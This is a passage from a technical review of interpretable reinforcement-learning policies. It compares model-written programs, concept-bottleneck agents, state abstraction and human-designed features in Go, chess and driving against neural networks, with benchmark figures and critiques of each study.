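Access to the source code raised the score on eight tasks, lowered it on three and made no difference on five. Programs written without it also beat the model-free networks on 15 of the 16 tasks, so the source code cannot be the main reason for the programs' lead. These are well-known public environments, though, and GPT-6 Astra's training data probably included their code and strategies for playing them. Withholding the files doesn't remove that prior knowledge, which the networks lacked when they began training.

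Some of the networks were also weak baselines. In FourRooms, the agent sees only nearby cells. The programs kept a map of what they had seen, while the model-free network, trained with DQN, worked from the current view. DreamerV3, a network-based learner that models its environment, reached 80% success there in all three runs, although it needed about 3.1 million steps, compared with 3,651 for the programs. Model-based learners also beat the programs on four of the 16 tasks, including both versions of BipedalWalker.

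On a StarCraft map where six units face 24 enemies, the model-free network never won within its budget of about two million steps. One run of the model-based learner reached an 80% win rate just as its budget ran out, so longer training might have narrowed the gap with the programs. The programs' clearest advantage is therefore how little training they needed. This advantage was smaller on BipedalWalker, where the program took about 530,000 steps to reach the target score and the model-free network took 633,000.

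The programs were not especially robust to new conditions. A program that always succeeded at dodging obstacles on an 8-by-8 grid succeeded only 15% of the time on a 6-by-6 grid with random starting positions. GPT-6 Astra then revised the program once, without running it, and success rose to 100%. Being easy to edit helps only if the strategy still suits the new situation, though, and the same approach worked less well in StarCraft. A program written for 8 marines against 9 won 94% of battles when revised for 10 against 11, but 14% when revised for 5 against 6 and none when revised for 27 against 30.

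### Learning from a fixed log

The programs did much worse at locomotion when the agent could not run them during development. In this offline setting, Zhang and colleagues gave the agent recorded actions and the source code. The scores below are averages on a scale where 0 is roughly random behaviour and 100 is roughly expert, although policies can score higher.

| Group of tasks | Program | Best network method |
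|---|---|---|
| Steering a ball through mazes | 176.9 | 62.0 |
| Walking a robot through mazes | 71.7 | 63.0 |
| Kitchen tasks | 90.2 | 54.4 |
| MuJoCo locomotion | 59.9 | 80.6 |
| Robotic hand | 17.4 | 34.8 |

On MuJoCo locomotion, the programs scored 20.7 points below the best network method and also below the 64.8 scored by a network that only imitated the recorded actions. The gap depended heavily on the recordings. The programs scored 105.6 on Hopper and 107.1 on Walker2d, close to the best networks, when the recordings included expert movement. They scored 25.5 and 17.4, compared with 95.0 and 81.8 for the best networks, when the recordings came from policies that were still learning.

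One of the Walker2d policies failed in a way typical of behaviour cloning. The agent chose it partly for how accurately it predicted the recorded actions that had led to good results. But when Zhang and colleagues ran it, the policy scored 3.7, and the robot ended up behind its starting point in at least 67 of 100 episodes.

Source code was much more useful in the kitchen tasks. On a data set with few complete demonstrations, the programs scored 96 with the code and 41 without it. The recorded rewards showed that something had been achieved but not what. The code defined when the task for each object counted as finished, so the agent could work out which recorded movements belonged to the kettle, the microwave and other objects. The networks didn't have that information, so the programs' lead in the kitchen may come more from access to the code than from being written as programs.

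### Programs against language models

A program can also replace a language model that chooses every move. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write policies for 16 one-player text games, such as Sudoku-style puzzles and blackjack. Their method keeps many versions of a program and chooses which to refine next, balancing improvements to the best version against trying different approaches. A version scores 0 if it makes an illegal move, and otherwise 0.5 plus half the game's reward. The search took 89 rounds on average.

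The finished programs averaged a reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort and 0.707 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The programs cost almost nothing to run, while testing GPT-5.2 with and without high reasoning effort cost about $640.

The programs' lead over GPT-5.2 is fragile. They beat it on three games, lost on five and tied on eight. Their average lead of 0.026 adds up to about 0.42 over the 16 games, less than the reward for winning one game outright. Lou and colleagues also played each game only five times with GPT-5.2 at high effort, compared with 20 for the programs. The search had improved the programs using feedback from many rounds of play, while the language models had no comparable practice. The researchers left two-player games out of this test because good policies for them often have to look ahead and anticipate an opponent.

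### Code that nobody can read

A policy written in Python can still be hard to interpret. The Pong program and parts of the StarCraft programs are easy to read. In one StarCraft program, a Stalker, a unit that shoots from a distance, retreats if a close-combat enemy comes within a distance of 2.8, or 5.7 if the Stalker has just fired. But the complete program is around 200 lines long, and some of those lines handle other maps. Another StarCraft program specifies the opening move of each of its six units by number, and a reader can see what those moves are but not why they work.

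Some of the offline policies are much harder to interpret. For HalfCheetah, the agent produced a kernel regression, which combines recorded actions, giving more weight to those taken in states similar to the current one. This policy was built from 10,000 recorded steps and scored 41.0, about as well as the recorded behaviour. A policy for Hopper used 48,000 recorded examples. The code for comparing states can be short, but the behaviour comes from the stored data, so reading the code may not show how the robot will move.

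Zhang and colleagues describe their programs as interpretable because people can inspect the rules, but they did not test whether readers could predict what a program would do or find a mistake in it. For the online tasks, they instructed the agent only to achieve the highest win rate or return, so nothing encouraged it to write a shorter or clearer program. A size limit, like the depth cap in *Scheduling That Speaks*, may reduce the return, but without one, a program can score better and still be no easier to understand than the network it replaces.

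## What does it cost to extract readable features from raw observations?

Most of the interpretable policies described so far were given readable features, as physical measurements or lists of objects. An agent that works from images has to extract them first. Extraction requires labelled examples and introduces errors, and it can lower return even when the rest of the policy is optimal.

### The concept bottleneck

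A concept bottleneck divides the policy into two parts. The first part, g, turns the observation into values for a fixed list of named concepts, such as "the door is open" or the height of the ball. The second part, f, chooses an action from those values alone, so the whole policy is π(s) = f(g(s)). In most experiments f is also a neural network, so the policy's features are readable but the function that maps them to actions is not.

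Researchers often train both parts together by minimising a joint loss:

```
L = L_reward + λ · L_concept
```

L_reward is the usual loss of the chosen reinforcement learning method, which falls as the policy's return rises. L_concept sums the errors in the predicted concepts, using squared error for quantities and a logarithmic penalty for yes/no concepts. The weight λ sets the trade-off between return and concept accuracy.

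Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, trained teams of agents this way in several games, including one where two agents cook and deliver tomato soup. The simulator supplied the true concept values, such as each agent's position and orientation. Grupen trained ten policies at each of nine values of λ from 0.01 to 10 and compared them with PPO networks that had the same layers but no concept loss. With λ at 0.5 or below, the concept policies matched the ordinary networks. Above 0.75 their return dropped, and at 5 or more it fell to zero in all but the simplest environment because the concept errors dominated the weight updates. The concepts and the network were the same at every λ, so the drop was search loss.

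The result at low λ is harder to interpret because training then does little to keep the concept values accurate, and a policy can perform well by hiding other information in them. Grupen takes the result as evidence that the concepts were sufficient for the tasks, but this hidden information could also explain it.

### From objects to relations to a tree

Delfosse and colleagues built agents with a readable form as well. Their SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents) play Atari games in four stages:

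1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as type, position, previous position, size and colour.
2. A fixed set of formulas computes relations from this list, such as the horizontal distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A small neural network with two layers of 64 units learns by PPO to choose actions from the relations and properties.
4. VIPER distils that network into a decision tree.

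The agents were tested on nine games, with 20 million frames of training and three random seeds per game. In a guided version, the researchers removed concepts and actions they considered unimportant and added rewards in some games. In Skiing, for example, the guided agent earned extra reward for approaching the flags and for speed.

| Game | SCoBot | Guided SCoBot | Pixel network | Pixel network, older setup |
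|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 10,433 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 | 51 |
| Boxing | 97 | 69 | 90 | 100 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 13,297 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 20.9 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 1,262 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −22,983 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots at least matched pixel networks on all nine games and beat them on five (Asterix, Boxing, Kangaroo, Seaquest and Tennis). The unguided SCoBots are the fairer comparison because, like the pixel networks, they received no extra rewards. Their results broadly support the claim, although their leads on Seaquest and Tennis are smaller than the variation between their runs.

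The pixel networks may have been a weak baseline, however. Pixel networks in the older setup scored about 17 times as much on Kangaroo and five times as much on Asterix. The older games are easier, because the newer version randomly repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. The older networks were also trained on clipped rewards, a common way to stabilise learning, while the newer ones were not. There are no SCoBot scores for the older setup, so it is unclear how much of the SCoBots' lead comes from the object lists.

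Removing the relations made the trees worse on six games but significantly affected the networks on only one, Seaquest. The relations add no information, because the formulas compute them from the object list. A network can do the subtraction internally, but an ordinary tree must approximate it with many tests, as in the 47-test version of the Pong rule. Removing the relations therefore increases the trees' form loss and leaves feature loss unchanged. The Seaquest result is search loss, because the network could still have computed the relations but apparently didn't learn to.

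These results leave out most of the cost of extraction, because the object lists came from software that reads the console's memory almost without error. To imitate a real detector, Delfosse and colleagues hid each object with 5% probability and added random errors to its position, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels in each direction. Agents trained with this noise did about as well as before on every game except Kangaroo. But this test used the neural network, not the tree, and the errors were random, whereas a real detector may consistently miss the same small or flickering object. According to the paper, detectors that learn without labels can replace the memory reader after training, but performance drops.

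Computing the relations takes time even when the objects are supplied. Unguided SCoBots trained for 12.5 hours on average, compared with 10.8 for the pixel networks. They took 25 hours on Seaquest, which has many objects. Removing unneeded concepts cut the average to 7.6 hours.

### Paying for labels

A network that predicts concepts needs examples with the correct values. The standard method assumes that a label is available for every state the agent visits in training, which can mean millions. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, reduced this number with a procedure that alternates between the two parts of the policy:

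1. Run the current policy and keep a random sample of the screens, since consecutive screens are nearly identical.
2. Train several concept networks on the labels collected so far, and request labels for the screens on which they disagree most.
3. Train the main concept network on all the labels, freeze it, and train the action part by ordinary reinforcement learning.
4. Repeat, because a better policy reaches situations that the earlier one never saw.

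| Task | Labels, standard method | Labels, LICORICE |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole from images | 4 million | 500 |
| DoorKey (grid world) | 4 million | 300 |
| DynamicObstacles (grid world) | 1 million | 300 |
| Boxing | 15 million | 3,000 |
| Pong | 10 million | 5,000 |

Both methods achieved nearly all the return of a network that received the true concept values. Cart-pole required repeated rounds, since using the whole budget in one round gave only 53% of that return. Predicting these concepts therefore reduced the return very little. The comparison can't establish whether they were the right concepts, because a policy with the true values has the same feature loss.

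Labeling is also more work than it seems, because each label gives the value of every concept for a screen. Pong has seven concepts, so 5,000 labels contain 35,000 values. The values came from the games' source code or memory, not from people, who would be slower and make mistakes.

Ye and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, a 2024 model that can read images, as the labeller. The resulting policies earned 83% and 88% of the maximum return in the two grid worlds, but less than 25% in the other three tasks. In Pong, GPT-4o got 87% of the sampled concept values wrong. Some of those concepts have hundreds of possible values, and some require comparing several frames. Newer models would probably do better. *CDE* (2025) relies less on accurate labels. It uses outlines of objects in the image as concepts, and treats a vision-language model's output as noisy training data instead of feeding it directly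 to the policy.

### Too few concepts, or too many mistakes

*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) separates the effect of having too few concepts from the effect of predicting them badly. Its concepts are yes/no statements, such as "the ball's horizontal velocity is below −1". On CartPole, with returns rescaled from 0 to 100, policies with two concepts never exceeded 38. Policies whose concept predictions were 85% accurate never exceeded 43, however many concepts they had. Three concepts predicted with 95% accuracy gave a return of 77.

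In a grid world, 95% concept accuracy was enough for a score of 93, but in Pong and a simulated insulin-dosing task it was not enough for near-optimal return. If a policy uses 20 concepts, each correct 95% of the time with independent errors, all 20 are correct in only 36% of states. Accuracy can be lower in more realistic scenes. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, reports a mean of 91.9% for concepts describing robot scenes, such as whether the robot has grasped an object.

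A concept matters to a decision if removing it would make the agent confuse states that need different actions. Raman and colleagues use this idea to bound the expected return lost when features are dropped. If ε is the largest difference in any action's expected return between two states with identical concept values, the best policy over those concepts loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². This bound is very loose. When γ is 0.99, it equals 20,000ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discounted return cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.005.

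The same idea works better for choosing concepts. The algorithm selects a limited number of concepts that separate the states whose action values differ most. With perfect concept predictions and a quarter of the candidate concepts, its policies beat those from the best alternative selection method on four of five tasks, by 159% on CartPole and 44% on insulin dosing. It did poorly on Pong.

### Extra channels

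Another remedy for missing concepts is to let some information bypass the bottleneck. Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) did this in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by adding a residual, a set of unnamed numbers that the network can use in any way. They tested it in a game of tag between two teams of two simulated robots, where the learned policy controls the defenders.

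| Defenders' policy | Win rate |
|---|---|
| All concepts | 0.83 |
| Without opponents' positions and orientations | 0.23 |
| The same reduced concepts, plus a residual of 23 numbers | 0.51 |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.19 |

Dropping two kinds of concept lowered the win rate by 0.60, and the residual recovered about half of that drop. Training with the residual was unreliable. Some runs nearly matched the full set of concepts, and others did much worse. The ordinary network could have represented any of these policies, so its low score is search loss. It trained without the concept labels that guided the other policies.

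The action part of the policy may depend mainly on the residual. *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that if the residual contains information about the concepts, the policy can act without using the concepts, and it adds a third term to the training loss to prevent this. Zabounidis and colleagues make the residual less correlated with the concepts, but even an uncorrelated residual can contain information about them. If a concept is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, its square is uncorrelated with it but still shows whether the concept is 0.

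Even a fully independent residual affects actions in ways that someone reading the concepts cannot see. When Zabounidis and colleagues moved the policies to real robots, supplying the true concept values raised the full-concept policy's win rate from 0.25 to 0.95. Doing so did not help the policy with the residual, which also lacked the two most important concepts. SCoBots have no such residual, because Delfosse and colleagues wanted every input to the decision to be understandable.

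### Leakage

Information can also get through the bottleneck inside the concept values, which is called leakage. Suppose an agent's only concept is "an enemy is near". The enemy is equally likely to be near or far, and equally likely to be on the left or the right. The agent should dodge away from a near enemy and stay still otherwise. With only this concept, it can be correct in every "far" case and half the "near" cases, or 75% overall.

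Now suppose the concept network outputs these probabilities:

| Enemy | Output for "an enemy is near" | Correct action |
|---|---|---|
| Near, on the left | 0.98 | Dodge right |
| Near, on the right | 0.90 | Dodge left |
| Far, on either side | 0.00 | Stay |

The action part can learn to dodge right when the concept prediction is above 0.94, dodge left when it is between 0.5 and 0.94, and stay otherwise, which makes it correct every time. The concept predictions also look perfect, since each one rounds to the right answer. A person who saw 0.90 would think the network was slightly less certain that an enemy was near, when the number encodes whether the enemy is to the left or right.

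*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as any accuracy above the best achievable with the true concepts. By that definition, leakage here is 25 percentage points. The paper exempts models with side channels, which can legitimately exceed that limit. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) instead counts side channels as another route for leakage.

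Raising λ is a poor way to stop the leaking. The leaking outputs add an average logarithmic penalty of about 0.031 per decision compared with outputs of exactly 1 and 0. If the extra accuracy lowers the reward loss by 0.25, leaking reduces the joint loss unless λ exceeds about 8. The network could instead output 0.999 and 0.998, which carry the same information for a penalty of less than 0.001, and λ would then have to exceed 300 to make leaking increase the joint loss.

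In this example, rounding the concepts to 0 or 1 before the action part receives them returns the score to 75%, which reveals the feature loss that leakage had hidden. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models built this way. However, *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that weaker leakage can occur even with values of 0 and 1. With several concepts, a network can encode useful information by giving the wrong value to a concept that doesn't matter. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that identifies men partly by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

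How the two parts are trained also matters. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three options. Joint training lets the reward shape the concept values, as in Grupen's policies. Sequential training fits the concept network first, then trains the second part on its predictions. Independent training fits the second part on the true concept values, so it cannot learn to use extra information encoded in the predictions. But for a policy that learns by trial and error, independent training needs the true values at every step, which is the labelling that LICORICE avoids. LICORICE is closer to sequential training. Its concept network is not rewarded for encoding extra information, although its probabilities may still carry some by accident.

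One test for leakage is to replace the predicted concepts with the true ones. In the example, both "near" outputs would become 1, the agent would always dodge right, and its score would fall to 75%. When Grupen did this in a game where agents share the work of cleaning up pollution, return fell only slightly, so those policies probably leaked little. Without such a test, matching an ordinary network's performance is weak evidence that a policy's concepts are sufficient.

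### Concepts found by the machine

If a machine finds its own concepts, nobody has to choose or label them. In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) tried this on a 7-by-7 Go board. Pravetz first trained an ordinary network that summarises each position as 128 numbers, then used K-means clustering to sort these summaries into 64 groups. Pravetz then trained a new policy whose only input was the current position's group number. The new policy won 99.1% of games against the Go program GnuGo, compared with 98.5% for the original network, so restricting the input in this way did not measurably weaken play against GnuGo.

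The groups affect play. When Pravetz assigned a position to a different group, the chosen move changed 69.4% of the time. One group covered 15.4% of positions, and playing random legal moves in those positions cut the win rate from 100% to 51.8%.

But GnuGo is easy to beat on such a small board. Another of Pravetz's agents put every position it met into the same group, so it followed one fixed strategy whatever was on the board, and it still won 98% of its games. Beating GnuGo is therefore not evidence that 64 groups preserve what a good player needs to know. On Breakout, where the agent bounces a ball off a paddle, the same method produced a bottleneck policy that earned 0.3 points per life, the same as random play, while the original network earned 15.1. In this case of feature loss, Pravetz explains, the groups mixed screens that looked similar but needed opposite actions because the ball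 was moving in different directions.

The Go policy is readable in one sense, since a 64-row table could list its preferred moves for each group of positions. But the groups have no names, and a neural network is needed to assign a position to one. The groups also depend partly on chance. When Pravetz repeated the clustering with different random seeds, the agreement between the results was 0.21, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 means identical groups.

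A person could name a group after looking through its positions, calling it "corner under attack", for example. The name would be useful only if it fitted nearly all the positions in the group and few outside it. Researchers could check this by asking people to sort new positions using only the names, then comparing their answers with the machine's. Pravetz suggests pairing the groups with descriptions in ordinary language but leaves that to future work. For now, a reader learns no more from "group 16" than from F13 in Qian and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man tree, so the Go result doesn't show that readable features can be extracted without a trade-off.

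## What do human-chosen features leave out?

Feature loss occurs when a policy's features cannot distinguish two situations that need different actions. For example, a list of the objects in Pong that omits their velocities can be the same whether the ball is moving towards the paddle or away from it.

### When merging is safe

Grouping situations like this is called state abstraction. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) sorted the grouping rules in earlier work into five types, which *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* reviews. Each rule below allows at least as much grouping as the one above it.

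| Two states may share a group if they have the same |
|---|
| Rewards, and chances of moving to each other group |
| Return for every action, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards |
| Return for every action, if the agent plays optimally afterwards |
| Best action, and return for that action |
| Best action |

Under each of the five rules, some policy over the groups is optimal for the original task, so feature loss is zero. Under the first four, an agent that finds the best policy for the merged task also has the best policy for the original one, but the last rule doesn't guarantee this.

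Suppose an agent at a fork can go left for a reward of 0.5, or go right into room A, where pressing a button gives 0.2. On other occasions the agent starts in room B, where pressing the button gives 1. Pressing the button is the best choice in both rooms, so features that cannot distinguish the rooms still allow an optimal policy: go left at the fork and press the button in either room. But an agent that averages the rewards from the two rooms will value "a room with a button" at 0.6, so it will go right at the fork and get only 0.2. The 0.3 it loses is search loss, even though the choice of features caused it.

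### What approximate merging can cost

Two states rarely match exactly, so Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, studied groups of states that are only similar. They proved the bound of 2ε/(1 − γ)² that Raman and colleagues later used to choose concepts, where ε is the most that any action's optimal return can vary within a group. The proof assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and has three steps:

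1. The agent plans with averages over each group. Each average can be off by ε, and the errors add up over future steps, so the agent's estimate for an action can be off by ε/(1 − γ).
2. The agent may overestimate a bad action and underestimate a good one, so a single choice can lose twice that amount.
3. The agent may make such a mistake at every step, which multiplies the loss by 1/(1 − γ) again and gives the bound.

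If γ is 0.95 and ε is 0.001, the three amounts are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.8. The highest possible return is 20, so the agent loses at most 0.8, or 4% of that return. Once ε reaches 0.025, the bound on the loss is 20, which is no lower than the most the agent could lose anyway.

Abel and colleagues also proved bounds for other kinds of similarity. The table shows these bounds for a task with 100 states and three actions, again with γ at 0.95. The last row also uses a constant, set to 1, that limits how much the states' total returns may differ.

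| What must be within ε | Largest possible loss | Bound is useless once ε reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal return for each action | 800ε | 0.025 |
| Rewards and chances of moving to each group | about 1.5 million ε | 0.000013 |
| Each action's share of the state's total return | 48,800ε | 0.0004 |

The second kind of similarity has the weakest guarantee, but it is the easiest for people choosing features to judge, because they only need to know what happens next. To judge the other two, they would need to know the optimal returns, which nobody knows before solving the task.

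Real losses can be much smaller than these worst cases. In one of the paper's five test tasks, an agent climbs a grid 10 cells high and 4 wide to reach a reward at the top. Only the agent's height matters, so the 40 states can be merged into 10 with no loss. In a task with 100 randomly connected states, no two states had identical returns, so exact merging removed none. Approximate merging did reduce the number of states, and the return declined smoothly as ε grew.

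In a task where a taxi collects and delivers passengers, the agent kept its full return up to an ε of about 0.02, and performance fell sharply soon after. Abel and colleagues explain that once merging the states removes a fact the agent needs to reach the goal, it can't earn any reward. The return may therefore stay the same after one feature is left out and fall to zero after the next. They also solved each task before merging its states, so the experiments show how much merging is possible but not how to choose features for an unsolved task.

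### Go: extra features that became unnecessary

DeepMind's Go programs are the best-known example of replacing human-chosen features with raw input. AlphaGo, which beat the European champion in 2015, combined neural networks with a search through possible continuations. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes the 48 "planes" its policy network received, 19-by-19 grids with a yes/no value for each point on the board. A few planes encoded the stones and how recently each was played. Most of the others encoded quantities that Go players count, such as a chain's liberties (the empty points next to it) and how many stones a move would capture. Two marked whether a move would win or escape a ladder, a long chase across the board.

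AlphaGo Zero used 17 input planes. Sixteen showed each player's stones over the last eight positions, and one showed the colour to play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports the Elo ratings in the table. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four.

| Program | Input features | Other differences | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
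| AlphaGo Fan | Human-designed | Learned first from human games; used fast simulated games to judge positions | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human-designed | Similar, with larger networks and more training | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Same as Lee | Zero's network design and learning algorithm, but still started from human games and used simulated games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Stones and history only | Learned only by playing itself | 5,185 |

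Zero also beat Lee by 100 games to 0, but features can explain only a small part of that result. Zero is rated 1,446 points above Lee, and Master had already gained 1,119 of those points with Lee's features. The remaining 327 points reflect at least three changes: the features, the simulated games and the human games used at the start. Other design choices mattered more. When the researchers trained different networks on the same games, switching to a more modern layer design added over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added around 600 more. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) credit the new algorithm more than the simpler input.

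In a cleaner test from the first AlphaGo paper, Silver and colleagues trained networks of the same size on human games, varying the number of input feature planes, then played each network against the 48-plane version.

| Planes | Moves predicted correctly | Games won without search | Games won with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (stones only) | 47.6% | 25% | 15% |
| 12 (adds history) | 54.7% | 30% | 34% |
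| 20 (adds liberties) | 54.7% | 38% | 40% |
| 48 (all) | 55.4% | 50% | 50% |

Going from 12 planes to 48 raised accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, but the 12-plane version won 34% of games with search, a deficit of about 115 Elo points. An earlier paper, *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014), also found a small effect on accuracy, which fell from 36.8% to 35.7% when the network did not receive liberties.

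The human features reduced AlphaGo's search loss by sparing its network from having to learn to calculate liberties and ladders. They added no information, because a program can calculate both from the stones. AlphaGo also received the stones, so the extra planes merged almost no positions and caused almost no feature loss. Zero had to learn the calculations, and Silver and colleagues note that it understood ladders only late in training, although ladders are among the first things human beginners learn.

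*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) measured how much Go-specific inputs reduce the training needed by KataGo, a program that also learns by playing itself. These inputs include liberties, ladders and areas that the opponent cannot capture. After about two days of training, KataGo was rated 1,329, while a version without these inputs and without two small shortcuts for ending games was rated 1,168. The second version needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach a given strength. The test ended at that point, so it doesn't show whether the gap would have closed later.

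Human concepts helped KataGo even more as prediction targets. The network was also trained to predict who would own each point at the end of the game and what the score would be. Without those targets, it was rated 1,139 and needed 1.65 times as much training. Predicting ownership gives the network more precise feedback than a single win or loss, without restricting its internal representation.

### Chess: a hand-written evaluation gives way

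Stockfish, a leading chess program, searches through millions of positions and needs a quick estimate of how good each one is. Until 2020 it used a formula that combined chess concepts chosen by experts, with weights tuned over many test games. The formula could give two positions the same estimate even if one was much better. Searching further ahead made up for some of these errors.

On 6 August 2020 the developers added a small neural network called NNUE, a design that came from shogi, or Japanese chess. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the network takes basic inputs and learns from the evaluations of millions of positions. A move changes only a few inputs, so the program can reuse most of the previous calculation, which makes the network "efficiently updatable".

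The network was still slower than the formula, so Stockfish used both at first. NCM's *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946* records a change that limited the network to positions where material was fairly balanced and used the formula for the rest. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, this hybrid gained 20 Elo points, which brought the network's total contribution to around 100. *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* reports that Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, was about 130 points stronger than version 11. The Stockfish project credits the network and the associated tuning for the improvement.

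The gap had widened by Stockfish 16. Pohl (2025), in *Comparison between SF 16 NNUE and SF 16 HCE*, tested that program with each evaluation against a range of other programs. The network version was rated 3,779 and the hand-written version 3,484. With that 295-point lead, the network version would be expected to score about 85% in a match between the two.

Jörg Oster replied to Pohl that the test was unfair to the old formula because the developers had been tuning the search to suit the network. Another reply supports this objection, citing an entry labelled "final HCE" on the same rating list. That entry, apparently the last version built around the hand-written formula, was rated 3,470. If so, later improvements to the search added only 14 points when combined with the formula. The 295 points therefore measure the whole switch to a learned evaluation, including the changes to the search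 that came with it. They also include both feature loss and form loss, because the network could detect other patterns and combine them in more complicated ways.

Stockfish's developers removed its hand-written evaluation in version 16.1. That release gained up to 27 points over its predecessor, but it also introduced a new network design and a second network for easily decided positions, so the removal may have contributed little to the gain.

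Human-designed features later returned as inputs to the network. Stockfish 18 added "threat inputs", marking the pieces under attack, and gained up to 46 points over version 17. Stockfish 19 removed redundant threat features, added features for pairs of pawns and gained up to 44 more. Both releases also changed the search or the training, so these gains are not due to the features alone.

Threats, like liberties in Go, can be calculated from the positions of the pieces, so the new inputs add no information. They probably help because ready-made features are most useful to limited models, and Stockfish's network has to be small enough to run on every position it searches. Relations between objects similarly helped the SCoBots' trees.

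### Driving: a list of vehicles, or the camera image

A modular driving system turns its sensor data into a list of vehicles, pedestrians and lanes, which a separate planner uses to choose a path. An end-to-end system learns to steer and brake directly from camera images, so it can use details that the list would omit. For example, if the list gives only each pedestrian's position and speed, the planner cannot distinguish someone who has seen the car from someone who is looking at a phone, even though the car should slow down more for the second person.

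nuPlan is a benchmark for planners, built from about 1,300 hours of recorded driving. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes its recordings, which come from four cities and include automatically labelled tracks of the surrounding vehicles and people. A planner can be tested in two ways. An open-loop test compares its intended path with the one a human driver took. A closed-loop test lets it drive in simulation, where its own mistakes affect what happens next.

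*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) found that a rule-based planner more than twenty years old beat every leading learned planner in closed-loop tests. That planner, the Intelligent Driver Model, is a short formula for following the vehicle ahead:

```
acceleration = a · [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s* / s)²]
s* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2·√(a·b))
```

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and Δv the speed at which the gap is closing. The desired gap, s*, grows with the car's speed and with Δv. The other letters are fixed settings. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, wants to travel at 15 and is 20 metres behind another vehicle. With typical settings (a = 1, b = 1.5, s₀ = 2 and T = 1.5), if both vehicles are moving at the same speed, the car accelerates at only 0.08 metres per second squared. If the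 vehicle ahead is 2 metres per second slower, the car brakes at 0.78 metres per second squared.

The learned planners probably did poorly for the same reason that behaviour cloning can fail. Most of them had learned to predict a recorded car's path, and the paper found that predicting the path well did not mean driving well in closed loop. The paper's hybrid of a rule-based planner and a learned one beat 24 other entries to win the 2023 nuPlan challenge.

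These results provide little evidence about feature loss, because the rule-based and learned planners both worked from lists of objects and lanes. They mainly show that imitation left the learned planners with a large search loss. A test of feature loss would compare two planners trained on the same recordings by the same method, one given the list and the other the camera images. This comparison would still need care, because the planner given images would have to learn to recognise vehicles as well as to drive.

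The rules' lead on nuPlan also ended in 2024, when PLUTO became the first learned planner to beat the best rule-based one. PLUTO was trained by imitation, and hand-written checks on its candidate paths contributed to the result. Ordinary traffic may also be too easy a test. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) built a set of rarer, harder situations and found that neither rule-based nor learned planners could handle them safely. Researchers continue to combine the two approaches, as in *Mosaic* (2026), a framework for building planners from rule-based and learned parts.

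### The bitter lesson and its limits

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own knowledge into systems. This "always helps in the short term", but progress then levels off. The breakthrough eventually comes from search and learning, which are general methods that keep improving as computing gets cheaper. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in methods for discovering things rather than what people have already discovered.

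The history of chess supports this less clearly than Sutton's summary suggests. Sutton credits deep search for Deep Blue's 1997 defeat of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but the program also relied on a handcrafted evaluation function, as Silver and colleagues point out in the first AlphaGo paper. Human features and large-scale search worked well together for more than two decades before a learned evaluation replaced the features in Stockfish. Even AlphaGo Zero had some built-in knowledge. Its designers gave it the rules, matched its network to the grid of the board, and trained it using the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change the game.

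In *A Better Lesson*, Brooks (2019) makes a similar objection about vision. The networks that Sutton praises for learning from images work well partly because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. On this view, human knowledge moved from the features into the design of the network. Sutton does allow for such general assumptions in his essay, though. The disagreement is partly about how much built-in knowledge a method can have and still count as general.

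Human features are most useful when data or computing is scarce. KataGo's features reduced the training it needed by about a third, which matters a great deal to a small team but less to a company that can afford to train for longer, and less still as computing gets cheaper. Go programs can generate as many games as their developers can pay for, whereas driving systems can practise in simulation but have few recordings of rare accidents, and their mistakes on real roads are dangerous. Saving data therefore matters more for driving. Prior knowledge can also reduce the number of trials, as it did for the programs that Zhang and colleagues' coding agent wrote.

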